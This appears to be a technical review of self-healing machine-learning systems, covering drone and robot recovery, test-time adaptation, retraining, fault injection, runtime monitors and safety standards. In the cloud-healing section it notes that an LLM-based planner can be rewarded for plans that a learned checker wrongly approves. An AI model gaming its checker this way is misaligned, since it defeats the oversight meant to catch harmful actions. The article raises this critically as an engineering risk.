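*FastHarness* (Lin, Du and colleagues, 2026) leaves the policy unchanged. GPT-6 Astra reviews the movements of a simulated robot that runs π0.5 and, when it finds an error, guides the robot through a correction. If two local attempts fail, the robot can aim for a state that GPT-6 Astra verified earlier in the run. Reviews become less frequent at stages that the robot has repeatedly handled well. Over repeated runs, this cut the average episode length from 85.5 to 52.0 minutes.

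The robot succeeded in 63 of 65 episodes across four tasks, or 97.2% if each task counts equally. A system that reviewed every group of movements scored 80%, but that figure comes from another report, which tried each task only five times. The four tasks are also easier for the policy, π0.5, than the benchmark as a whole. π0.5 alone averages about 32% on them but only 6.9% across all 42 tasks, according to Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *Towards Agentic Robots*.

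In eight episodes of an object-sorting task, all 16 recoveries returned the robot to normal operation, but this count excludes any failure that didn't trigger a recovery. In one attempt to fold clothes, GPT-6 Astra reviewed the robot 20 times without starting a recovery, and the task failed with a score of 0.2. A system can therefore have a 100% recovery rate and still miss failures, so a useful report has to include both the recovery rate and the missed failures.

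In another run, the robot dropped a bottle and picked it up again. The recovery took 50 control steps, or two seconds of robot movement, but eight minutes in real time, presumably because the robot spent most of it waiting for reviews. A bottle can be left on a table that long, but the drone would have to land first, so this kind of recovery could follow a fallback but not replace it.

### Adapting without correct answers

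These recoveries leave the model's weakness in place unless someone retrains it. Test-time adaptation tries to correct the model during operation, using only the inputs it receives. An adaptive flight controller can measure the difference between the intended and actual motion, but an image classifier in operation has no comparable measure of error because nobody provides the correct answer.

*Tent* (2020) uses the model's own uncertainty instead. The method adjusts the model to reduce the entropy of its predictions:

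H = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

Here pₖ is the probability the model gives to class k. Suppose the drone's detector gives an object a 0.6 probability of being a cable and 0.4 of being a branch. The entropy is 0.67, and moving the prediction to 0.9 and 0.1 lowers it to 0.33. This improves the prediction if the object is a cable. If it is a branch, the entropy still falls by the same amount, but the probability of the correct answer drops from 0.4 to 0.1.

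The method can still help because it adjusts a small set of parameters that affect every image. If dusk has changed all the images in a similar way and most predictions are still right, making those predictions more confident may also correct some of the others.

Shared parameters can also lead to collapse, in which the model gives the same few answers to every input. In an invented example, adaptation can change only one number, b, which the model adds to the log-odds of "cable" for every image. (The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the probability of "cable" divided by the probability of "branch", so probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 give 0.41.) In a batch of ten images, the model gives "cable" a probability of 0.6 for six images and "branch" a probability of 0.6 for the other four.

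1. Raising b makes the model more certain about the six images and less certain about the four. The six outweigh the four, so b goes up.
2. Once b passes 0.41, the other four images favour "cable" too.
3. Raising b now lowers the entropy of all ten images, so it keeps rising until the model calls everything a cable with near certainty.

The entropy is then almost zero, which is the best score the method can achieve, and the model is wrong about every branch.

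Small batches and highly correlated inputs increase the risk of collapse, according to *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026). If the drone follows a power line for a minute, cables could fill many consecutive batches and push b upwards before any trees appear.

### Safeguards against collapse

*Tent* argues that minimising entropy doesn't need the limits that other self-supervised methods place on their updates. Later researchers found that it does need such limits, at least over long periods, and have proposed several.

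One safeguard is to update the model on only some of the inputs. EATA, for example, uses only low-entropy images and skips those that are nearly the same as earlier ones. According to *RDumb++* (2026), this slows collapse but does not prevent it when conditions keep changing quickly. The filter also lets through images that the model gets wrong with high confidence. *Not Every Correction Helps* (2026) argues that entropy and confidence measure only how certain the model is. Its alternative keeps the model frozen and adapts using information accumulated from earlier inputs. Another method, SAR, looks for parameter values at which small changes hardly affect the entropy (*A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts*, 2023).

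Engineers can also restore the original model at intervals. RDumb does this about every 1,000 steps. A fixed schedule may discard useful adaptation, or it may act only after the model has collapsed. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, therefore reset when the predictions become unusually concentrated. They average the logits over a batch, convert the averages to probabilities p̂ₖ and compute

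C = Σₖ p̂ₖ ln p̂ₖ

With two classes, C is −0.69 if the average prediction is evenly split and −0.06 if 99% of the probability is on one class. When C exceeds its running average, the system resets the layers nearest the output, where damage from wrong labels tends to start. The further C is above the average, the more layers the system resets. A second mechanism pulls important parameters back towards values that worked earlier.

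Lim and colleagues report a 44% improvement (presumably relative, not in percentage points) over the best earlier method on CCC-Hard, a long stream of images with gradually changing distortions. Their warning sign could still give a false alarm on the drone. Over a forest, nearly every obstacle really is a branch, so a sudden concentration of predictions on "branch" may be correct.

Models that adapt without resets do not always collapse. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) ran three methods without resets on 256 batches of small images that cycled through six severe distortions, and none collapsed. Tent's accuracy on images with random noise was 74.4% the first time and 76.4% when the noise returned 160 batches later. But the stream was only about a quarter as long as RDumb's interval between resets, so the result is weak evidence about weeks of flying.

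Adaptation can also undermine a monitor's statistics. Some systems use a betting martingale, like the one for unfamiliar images, to decide when and how to adapt, and calculate it from the adapting model's own outputs. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) examines how this can break exchangeability. Each update changes how the model scores inputs, so new scores and old calibration scores no longer come from the same process. The false-alarm guarantee then fails even if the weather and the camera haven't changed. The drone could instead run the monitor on a frozen copy of the detector, but that copy can't show whether the adapted detector is getting worse.

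### Retraining on operational data

Retraining takes longer than test-time adaptation but can use evidence about which answers were right. Engineers first have to choose which data to train on. Recova trains its task policy on successful runs and human demonstrations of the task, and its recovery policy on human recoveries and automatic recoveries that passed the monitor's check. It logs failed movements but doesn't train on them, because a policy that learns by imitation would copy them.

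This makes the monitor's check more important, because the recovery policy learns from a bad example if the monitor wrongly passes a recovery. If a monitor misses a failure, as in the clothes-folding run, nobody knows there is anything to repair. Engineers can reduce this problem by labelling a random sample of the flights without alarms as well as the flights with them. They also need to diagnose a failure before retraining, so that they don't retrain on corrupted data like the batch in Rauba and colleagues' example.

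Qi and colleagues compared different kinds of extra data on one simulated task, picking up trash. They added roughly equal amounts of data and tested each version 40 times.

| Added data | Share of goal conditions met |
|---|---|
| None | 0.63 |
| Ordinary successful runs | 0.64 |
| A separately written recovery for each failure | 0.27 |
| One shared recovery program per type of failure | 0.76 |
| Shared programs, also run from altered failures | 0.84 |

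Training on ordinary successes hardly helped, presumably because the policy could already handle those situations. The separately written recoveries all worked, but training on them made the policy much worse. Qi and colleagues attribute this to similar failures having very different solutions, which left the policy with no consistent pattern to learn.

Retraining can also cause forgetting, in which a model improves on new cases but loses older abilities. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) identifies forgetting and the build-up of errors from wrong labels as the two critical failures of continual test-time adaptation. A simple defence against forgetting is to include the original data in the retraining, if they are still available. Qi and colleagues draw half of the training examples from the original demonstrations and half from the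 recoveries. If the drone's engineers had 100,000 old images and 1,000 new images of cranes, this method would show the model each crane image about 100 times as often as each old image, while still training it on branches and cables.

Updating the model also takes time. Each stage of training in Recova took one to three hours on eight graphics processors, after people and robots had collected the data. In RoboCoEvo, the simulation alone took 36 processor hours to produce data for one task. The drones have to fly with the old detector until the new one is ready, so their operator should keep them away from construction sites until then.

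### Accepting a repair

An updated detector may correct the errors on cranes but introduce a new fault that every drone in the fleet would share. Engineers can limit this risk in four steps.

1. **Check it before use.** The test should include both the original failure and ordinary flights. Han and colleagues recommend independent tests that stay outside the update process, so that their results never influence the repair under test. The tests should also cover each task separately. In RoboCoEvo's second round, average success on the household tasks rose, but success at setting mousetraps fell from ten of 40 runs to seven. This could easily be chance, but an average would hide a real decline too.
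2. **Apply it to a limited part.** The new detector can first run alongside the old one without influencing the flight. After that, a few drones can use it.
3. **Compare results.** The old and new detectors should fly similar routes in similar weather. Suppose the old one misses an obstacle on one delivery in 1,000. The new one would need about 3,000 deliveries without a miss to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower. Ten drones that each make 20 deliveries a day would take 15 days.
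4. **Keep a way back.** Engineers should store the old detector together with its monitor and thresholds, since RoboCoEvo's detectors worked poorly with a different version of the policy. Going back also brings back the original fault, so the ban on construction sites has to return with it.

A recovery action may be irreversible. If a drone drops its parcel to save weight, or a data centre restarts a server that holds unsaved work, restoring the old software doesn't undo the loss. Preventing such losses therefore depends mostly on the check before use.

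### Checking a plan with a learned model

*Safe and Adaptive Cloud Healing* (Tan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies such a check to cloud systems. A large language model reads the logs, measurements and alarms, then writes a recovery plan from a list of permitted actions, such as restarting a service, adding capacity or redirecting traffic. A second learned model predicts the result of each action in turn and scores the plan on the predicted risk and the severity of any remaining fault. The system carries out the plan only if the score passes a threshold. Otherwise, it can try again with a different prompt or record the case for later analysis.

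The tests used a dataset of faults deliberately introduced into OpenStack, a widely used cloud platform. With the check, the system had a safety score of 0.89 and recovered in 72 seconds on average. When it carried out plans without checking them, the safety score fell to 0.58 and recovery took 77 seconds, so the check didn't slow recovery overall. Tan and colleagues leave the safety score out of their list of metrics, which makes the size of this gain hard to interpret. If the score depends on the same learned model that approves the plans, the comparison is partly circular.

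They also claim to reduce recovery time by over 40%, but their own results show a reduction of 15% from the nearest competitor's 85 seconds and 37% from the 115 seconds of the slowest method with a reported time.

The learned model can approve a harmful plan if its training data lacked the relevant fault. Suppose two services share a disk, and restarting both at once corrupts it. If this has never happened, the model may predict two ordinary restarts and give the plan a high score. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their system may still produce risky plans for extremely rare faults. The check can also fail if it starts with incorrect information about the system, or if another server breaks while the plan is running.

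Training may make such errors more common. The system learns which prompts lead the language model to good plans, and part of its reward is for plans that pass the learned model's check. It can therefore earn reward for plans that the learned model wrongly approves. The rest of the reward depends on how quickly the system recovers and what resources it uses, which should discourage plans that fail outright but may not discourage those that do damage later. A few fixed rules, such as never restarting every copy of a service at once, would help because they don't depend on the learned model's predictions.

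## Testing whether self-healing works

A monitor can be very accurate and still leave the drone no safer, because the outcome also depends on what the fallback does after each alarm. Suppose engineers simulate 1,000 deliveries, 20 of which would fail. They then repeat the same flights with a monitor that can order an early landing:

| Monitor's response | Flights | Result without self-healing | Result with self-healing |
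|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm on a failing flight | 16 | 16 fail | 12 land safely, 4 fail |
| No alarm on a failing flight | 4 | 4 fail | 4 fail |
| Alarm on a sound flight | 49 | 49 deliver | 48 land safely without delivering, 1 fails |
| No alarm on a sound flight | 931 | 931 deliver | 931 deliver |

Failures drop from 20 to 9, but there are also 48 harmless interruptions. The monitor judged 94.7% of the flights correctly. A monitor that never raised an alarm would be correct for 98% of them but would prevent no failures.

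The same monitor could do harm. If the fallback saved only four of the 16 failing flights and crashed five of the 49 sound ones, 21 flights would fail, one more than without self-healing. The benefit also shrinks when failures are rare. If only two flights in 1,000 would fail and the other rates stayed the same, the system would prevent an average of 1.2 failures and cause 1.0. A test in which many flights fail can therefore make self-healing look more useful than it will be in service.

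*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes three measures for the whole system. Safety gain is the hazard the monitor removes, residual hazard is the hazard that remains, and availability cost is the service lost. If every failure counts equally, the example has a safety gain of 0.011 per flight, a residual hazard of 0.009 and an availability cost of 0.049.

Reporting the measures separately matters because a combined score can hide harm. *CRRL* (2026), a study of recovery in simulated driving, compares two systems that could both recover from trouble. The one trained with the paper's new method earned more reward in every scenario but had modestly more collisions, which the paper calls a worthwhile trade-off. Darvishi found a similar conflict in tests of the recovery controller for connected devices. The version that acted without human help most often (96.3%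 of cases) had a recovery rate of 85.1% and broke its operating limits in 8.9% of cases. The full controller acted alone in 86.8% of cases, recovered in 92.4% and broke its limits in 2.7%.

### Running the comparison

Fault injection means deliberately causing faults to see how a system responds. A fair test of the drone could work like this:

1. Fly each simulated route without faults, once with self-healing and once without. This shows how often the system interrupts healthy flights.
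2. Inject one fault at a time, and vary when it starts and how severe it is.
3. Combine faults, including a second one that arrives during the response to the first. JPL's minimum requirement ruled out this case, but weather and worn parts won't respect it. Twenty types of fault make 190 pairs.
4. Vary the wind, light and terrain.
5. Run the complete loop, with realistic delays, until the drone lands or crashes.
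6. Repeat every run with self-healing switched off, keeping the route, gusts and fault the same.

Ordinary tools can produce many of these faults. The *Failure Injection* documentation for PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, describes commands that stop a sensor or freeze its reading. Another command makes a motor's speed controller report ten times the real speed and a tenth of the real voltage. Engineers can also connect real computers to a simulated world, as *FaultGene* (2026) does for driving software. Its test rig delays sensor data, misaligns sensors and flips single bits inside the processors.

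Repeating the same runs makes the comparison more sensitive. In the example, self-healing changed the result of 13 flights, improving 12 and worsening one. If it had no real effect, a split that uneven would occur by chance about once in 300 experiments. If the engineers had instead compared two unrelated sets of 1,000 flights, a gap as large as 20 against 9 would occur by chance about once in 25 experiments.

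A system's surroundings can affect both how it responds to a fault and whether that response succeeds. In *Self-Healing Visual Recovery for Autonomous Ground Vehicles Using Camera-Only Visual Odometry* (2026), researchers made a simulated vehicle lose the line it was following 119 times. The vehicle found the line again just by turning on the spot in 10% of cases on a smooth oval and 53% on a course with narrow turns. Because the simulator recorded exactly when each fault began, the researchers could measure recovery times precisely.

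A fault can slow a drone without stopping it from completing its flight. *MAVFI* (2021) tested the effect of faults by flipping single bits in the software of a simulated drone. In the hardest of four environments, the success rate fell by 9.7%. Among successful flights, the longest took 63% to 93% more time than in fault-free runs, depending on the environment. Automatic detection and recovery, using the better of two detectors, removed more than half of that extra time. The extra time matters for a drone with a small battery, and a test that counted only crashes would miss it.

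### Faulty inertial sensors

Khan, Ivaki and Madeira, in *A Comprehensive Study on Drones Resilience*, tested sensor faults on ten drone routes over Valencia, simulated with PX4. Ninety seconds after take-off, they corrupted the readings from the accelerometer, the gyroscope (which measures rotation) or both. They did this in seven ways, such as freezing the readings or replacing them with random values. Each fault lasted between 2 and 30 seconds. They did 840 runs with faults and ten without, and all ten fault-free runs completed their missions.

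Khan and colleagues counted a mission as failed if the drone crashed or activated its failsafe, PX4's built-in fallback. The last column below combines their failure rates with the share of failures that were crashes.

| Fault | Missions failed | All runs ending in a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerometer only | 73% | 57% |
| Gyroscope only | 88% | 55% |
| Both | 96% | 45% |
| Any of these, for 2 seconds | 80% | 58% |
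| Any of these, for 30 seconds | 90% | 30% |

Faults in both sensors ended almost every mission but caused fewer crashes than faults in one, because the failsafe activated more often. Short faults caused nearly twice as many crashes as long ones. The failsafe took at least 1.9 seconds to activate, so a two-second fault may often have ended before the failsafe responded but after the drone had lost control. (The paper gives 62.5% as the overall rate of failsafe activation among failed missions, but its table suggests that this is the crash rate.)

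This was a harsh test because Khan and colleagues assumed that each fault affected all the redundant sensors, so switching to a spare could not help. The results show where PX4 was vulnerable, but not how many drones the failsafe saved, because the team didn't repeat the runs with the failsafe disabled.

### Detection that comes too late

In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) tested the same faults with and without a monitor. They simulated a car that had to pass certain checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and finish within a fuel budget. They injected bad high-level commands, such as skipping a checkpoint, which could ruin the mission without causing a collision. Each system faced the same traffic, layouts and fault schedules in 108 runs.

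| System | Successful missions | Runs with the fault detected | Fallbacks per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 44% | 0% | 0 |
| Monitor of the present state | 44% | 41% | 30.3 |
| Simplex, checking driving safety only | 44% | 0% | 1.4 |
| Monitor that predicts the mission's future | 73% | 59% | 5.4 |

The second system detected the fault in 41% of runs and used its fallback about 30 times per run, but it completed no more missions than a car without a monitor. Its alarms often came when the mission was already hard to save. The successful monitor predicted the next few steps before allowing a command, and replaced bad commands with slower driving in the lane.

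A further test showed even more clearly that detecting more problems does not guarantee more successful missions. When the successful monitor looked one step ahead, it detected 97% of future problems, and 52% of missions succeeded. When it looked eight steps ahead, it detected only 75% of problems, but 73% of missions succeeded.

In all 30 failures that Tsai and Hariri analysed for this system, the fallback had activated but could not save the mission. Better planning after the alarm might therefore help more than a better monitor. Simplex had no information about checkpoints or fuel, which makes its result less surprising.

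The numbers are somewhat uncertain for two reasons. The 108 runs used only three random seeds and three checkpoint layouts, so they were probably not independent enough for the reported margins of eight or nine percentage points to be accurate. The test for unnecessary interventions also seems very small. Its success rates without faults were 67%, 83% and 100%, all multiples of one sixth, which suggests six runs for each setting.

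### Choosing which faults to inject

Nobody can test every fault at every moment of a flight, so *Avis* (2021) chose sensor faults based on the drone's flight mode. The same fault may be harmless in cruise and dangerous during landing. *Avis* found unsafe conditions 2.4 times as efficiently as an earlier method and uncovered ten unknown bugs in PX4 and ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot.

Tests can also miss faults that spread between layers of a system. Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Fault Injection Planning for Multi-Layer Self-Healing AI Infrastructure*, studied this in data centres full of graphics processors. Hardware produces signals such as temperature readings, firmware reports them, management software diagnoses the fault, and a fourth layer orders repairs. They graphed how faults spread between components on three computer platforms, using 72,550 repair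 tickets for the oldest and design documents for the newer two. The manufacturer's ordinary test plans had 233 to 459 tests each but covered only 20–25% of the links in these graphs, because each test stayed within one layer.

Their method picks the next fault by giving every candidate a score:

score = 0.4H + 0.3B + 0.3(1 − C)

H is how often such a fault has occurred, B is the share of components it could affect, and C is the share of its links that earlier tests have covered. A worn rotor with H = 0.6, B = 0.2 and all its links tested (C = 1) scores 0.30. A short circuit with H = 0.1, B = 0.5 and no tested links (C = 0) scores 0.49, so engineers test it next, even though it is much rarer. After each test, the method updates C and scores the candidates again.

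In simulation, the method covered every link in 9 to 12 tests. On the two newer platforms, choosing from the same candidates at random typically took 11 and 14 tests, against 9 and 12 for the method. Most of the gain therefore came from testing across layers at all, and the scoring added a little more. (One link supposedly appears in 80,493 tickets, more than the whole dataset contains, so at least one of these counts needs explaining.)

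Full coverage is also a weaker result than it sounds, because a link counted as covered in the simulation if past records or the graph indicated that the fault would spread along it. Kulkarni and colleagues ran only four of the tests on real hardware. All four confirmed the predicted links and revealed weaknesses that the graph had not shown. In one, a fault made some sensors disappear, and the health checker raised no alarm because it examined only sensors that still gave readings. In another, a false temperature alert passed through the management software unchecked.

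None of the four physical tests reached the layer that orders repairs, so they didn't show whether self-healing worked from start to finish. The graph can also leave out faults that have never occurred. Kulkarni and colleagues also suggest using the method on autonomous vehicles, where it could help test how a smeared lens affects the detector, the planner and the landing.

### What a clean record proves

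Suppose a test includes 300 independent failures and the monitor catches them all. If its true miss rate were p, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which equals 5% when p is 0.0099. Engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%. This upper limit is about 3/n for n failures with no misses. A single miss in 300 would raise it to about 1.6%.

The independence of the failures matters as much as their number. If the 300 failures are slight variations on 30 events, the evidence may be closer to that from 30 independent failures, which would support a limit of only about 10%.

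The limit also applies only to failures of the kind tested. Suppose 10% of the failures in service come from unfamiliar objects that the test left out, and the monitor misses all of these failures. The overall miss rate could then be almost 11%, even though the monitor caught every failure in the test. The drone may also not survive a failure that the monitor catches, so engineers have to test separately whether the fallback works.

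Many published tests are much smaller. *SLAM-Based Navigation and Fault Resilience in a Surveillance Quadcopter* (2025) reports eight recoveries in ten simulated rotor failures and calls the performance consistent. With ten runs, the true recovery rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

Measuring the rate of false alarms also requires long records. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested a collision monitor on 50 minutes of driving. Even when it raised a false alarm every two minutes, the monitor missed about half of the collision episodes. The paper acknowledges that 50 minutes is too short to measure a rate of one false alarm an hour. Even with no false alarms in that time, the true rate could still have been 3.6 an hour.

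Flight testing alone is impractical for very rare failures. To show that fewer than one delivery in a million fails, the drone's operator would need about three million deliveries without a failure. At 200 deliveries a day, this would take 41 years, and any software update during that time would weaken the evidence. A simulator could run three million deliveries much sooner, but only in conditions its programmers included.

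### Standards and binding rules

None of the main technical standards specifies how many test flights would prove that self-healing works. They mostly require developers to define the conditions under which a system works and to justify that claim with evidence.

The standard closest to the drone example is F3269, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It covers runtime assurance, the general name for designs like Simplex. Developers must identify the conditions in which at least one monitor and at least one fallback have both been shown to work, and use the system only in those conditions. If the monitor has been shown to work in clear daylight and in fog, but landing has been shown to work only in clear daylight, the drone may fly only in clear daylight.

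Under F3269, developers must also measure the delays from sensor input to completed recovery, prevent harmful jolts during switching, and detect failures in the monitor and fallback. The standard only recommends keeping the false-alarm rate acceptable and preventing repeated switching. It does not cover flight outside the computed conditions.

Three other documents concern mainly road vehicles:

- ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as a detector that can't recognise an unusual obstacle. Developers have to test known dangerous scenarios, search for unknown ones and show that the remaining risk is acceptable.
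- UL 4600 requires a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that an autonomous product is safe enough. The developer chooses the tests but has to defend the choice and keep checking the argument against experience in service.
- ISO/PAS 8800 covers safety-related AI in road vehicles, including its training data, testing and monitoring in operation.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published guidance for two levels of machine learning: systems that assist people and systems that work in a team with them. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* explains that EASA applies the idea of an operational design domain to the learned component as well as to the aircraft. Safety authorities also recommend training data that represent this domain, and EASA stresses the need to detect out-of-distribution inputs.

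EASA is now turning its guidance into rules. Its proposed specifications respond to the European Union's AI Act. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply them to particular areas of aviation. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the first proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, with reinforcement learning and generative AI to follow. It therefore covers the technique used in the drone's obstacle detector, but a drone that decides by itself where to land seems to go beyond both levels of human involvement.

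| Document | Edition or stage | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| ASTM F3269 | 2021 edition, which ASTM lists as active | Voluntary |
| ISO 21448 | 2022 edition | Voluntary |
| UL 4600 | Third edition, 2023 | Voluntary |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | 2024 specification, not yet a full ISO standard | Voluntary |
| EASA's concept paper | Issue 02 published; comments on a proposed Issue 03 closed on August 12, 2026 | Guidance |
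| EASA's AI specifications | Proposed in 2025 | None until adopted |
| EU AI Act | In force, with duties that start in stages | Binding law |

A voluntary standard can become binding if a law or contract requires it, and a regulator may accept it as one way to meet a rule. The AI Act applies to aircraft mainly through aviation rules, which EASA is still developing. Following a standard doesn't replace permission to operate, so a robotaxi company could satisfy UL 4600 and still lose its California permit.

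### Certifying for conditions nobody foresaw

Engineers disagree about whether these methods can cover unforeseen conditions. The argument for certifying in advance is that one fallback, such as a safe landing, can handle problems with many causes, including unforeseen ones. ASTM expects its approach to help regulators accept complex functions that have been hard to certify by traditional methods.

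This argument works only if the monitor detects the problem and the fallback still works under the unforeseen condition. On Ariane 5, the condition that disabled the active unit had already disabled its backup. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* raises the more basic difficulty that developers usually choose machine learning because they can't fully specify the operating conditions. Requiring a complete specification before approval therefore removes much of the reason to use it.

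Limiting where and when the system operates partly solves the problem. An operator could start with daytime flights over empty fields, then add roads and towns as evidence accumulates. This excludes some unknown conditions and reduces the harm from others, but it makes the service less useful and can't exclude every surprise, such as a new crane beside a field. The system also needs new tests whenever the limits change, as Hakuto-R's change of landing site showed.

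Monitoring after release can find dangerous conditions that testing missed, because a fleet in service makes many more flights. If a dangerous condition occurs on one flight in 10,000, a programme of 1,000 realistic test flights has less than a 10% chance of meeting it, while a fleet that makes 200 deliveries a day meets it about once every 50 days. However, the people below the first affected drone bear the risk, so monitoring makes more sense as an addition to testing and limits than as a substitute for them.

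When monitoring its vehicles, the operator also needs to record both near misses and crashes, report them to someone outside the company, and decide beforehand which events will ground the fleet. To prevent failures from recurring, as Waymo's did in construction zones, a regulator could require the operator to reproduce each one in a test, show that the repair prevents it, and repeat the test before every later update.
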